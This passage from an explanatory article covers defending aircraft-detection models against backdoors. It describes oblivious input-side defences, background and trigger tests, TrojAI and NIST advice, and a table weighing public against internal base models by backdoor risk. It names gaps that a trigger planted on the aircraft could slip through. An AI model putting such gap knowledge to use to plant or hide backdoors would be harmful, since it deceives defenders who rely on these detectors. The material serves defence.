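If a scan of the model can fail, a defender can focus on the inputs instead. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies defenders who judge each input as it arrives. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025) aim to remove a backdoor's effect without first determining whether there is one.

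The central idea is to exploit structure in the data (MIT lecture notes, 2026). A toy example is a model that should compute f(x) = 3x but has a backdoor that makes it return 100 when x is 7. To find f(7) safely, the defender picks a random number, say 2, and queries the model for f(9) and f(2). Subtracting gives 27 − 6 = 21, the correct answer, without using 7 as an input. If the random numbers are drawn evenly from a suitable range, each query looks random by itself, so the attacker can't force it to contain the trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, at most 2% of these calculations go wrong, and repeating them with other random numbers reduces the risk further.

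The method needs no access to the model's code or weights, and an attacker can't evade it by planting a backdoor around one chosen input. But it relies on adding inputs together and subtracting labels to recover the correct answer, which nobody can do with photographs of airfields and the names of aircraft. Until someone finds a usable structure in such images, the method is promising in theory but isn't a working defence for an aircraft detector.

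### Testing with the aircraft or the background removed

Shaya's test for background shortcuts needs no new labels, because the existing boxes mark what to blank out. A simpler version avoids the extra training runs by testing the finished detector. The developer covers each aircraft with a patch of nearby tarmac and counts how often the detector still draws a box there. Black rectangles are less suitable because they look unfamiliar and have the outline of the aircraft's box.

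These tests can reveal when a detector reports aircraft because of a parking stand, but they will miss a trigger on the aircraft itself unless that trigger appears in the test images. Developers can test for simple triggers by pasting marks, such as yellow squares, onto the aircraft, but they can try only a tiny share of all possible triggers. They can also use heat maps of the pixels that influenced an answer, although Reese and colleagues warn that these may not work for object detection.

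### Official advice

The TrojAI report of January 2026 recommends that organisations have a dedicated team or certification body attack and test models before critical systems rely on them. Because no single safeguard is enough, it advises combining careful data sourcing, checks on a model's origin, filtering of inputs during use, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring. To limit processing during use, a quick filter can set suspicious images aside for slower analysis later. NIST also warned in 2025 about relying on pretrained models.

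This advice fits the measurements, which show large gaps in every defence. But the TrojAI recommendations don't include a pass mark, such as the highest acceptable rate of missed backdoors, so each organisation has to set its own.

### Three starting points compared

The table compares the choices for an aircraft detector. A vetted internal model here means one that the organisation trained itself, using data of recorded origin, and whose weights it keeps private.

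| | Training from scratch | Public base model | Vetted internal base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results with few labels | Poor (F1 of 26.0 with 19 images in the Preligens vehicle test) | Much better (61.4 in the same test with ImageNet weights) | Probably similar, if the organisation has enough images to train it well |
| Main cost | Many more labelled aircraft | Checking and scanning | Data and computing (the ATRNet-STAR dataset alone cost about $200,000) |
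| Deception through the base model | None, though other adversarial attacks still work | Highest risk, because anyone can download the weights | Lower risk until the weights leak or an enemy captures them |
| Who could plant a backdoor | Insiders, or suppliers of data and software | The same people, plus the publisher and anyone who altered the file | The same people as for training from scratch, but one fault reaches every detector built on the model |
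| Most useful checks | Data checks and a scan of the finished model | Signature, comparison with the original, scans before and after fine-tuning | Full record of origin, restricted access, the same two scans |

Training from scratch makes sense mainly for common aircraft with thousands of labelled examples. An internal base model is hard to justify for a single detector, but its cost per detector falls as more units use it.

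Many organisations will probably choose something in between and train a checked public model further on private overhead images. This should move its features away from those of the public version, but a planted backdoor could remain, so the finished detector needs the same scans as any other model with a public base.
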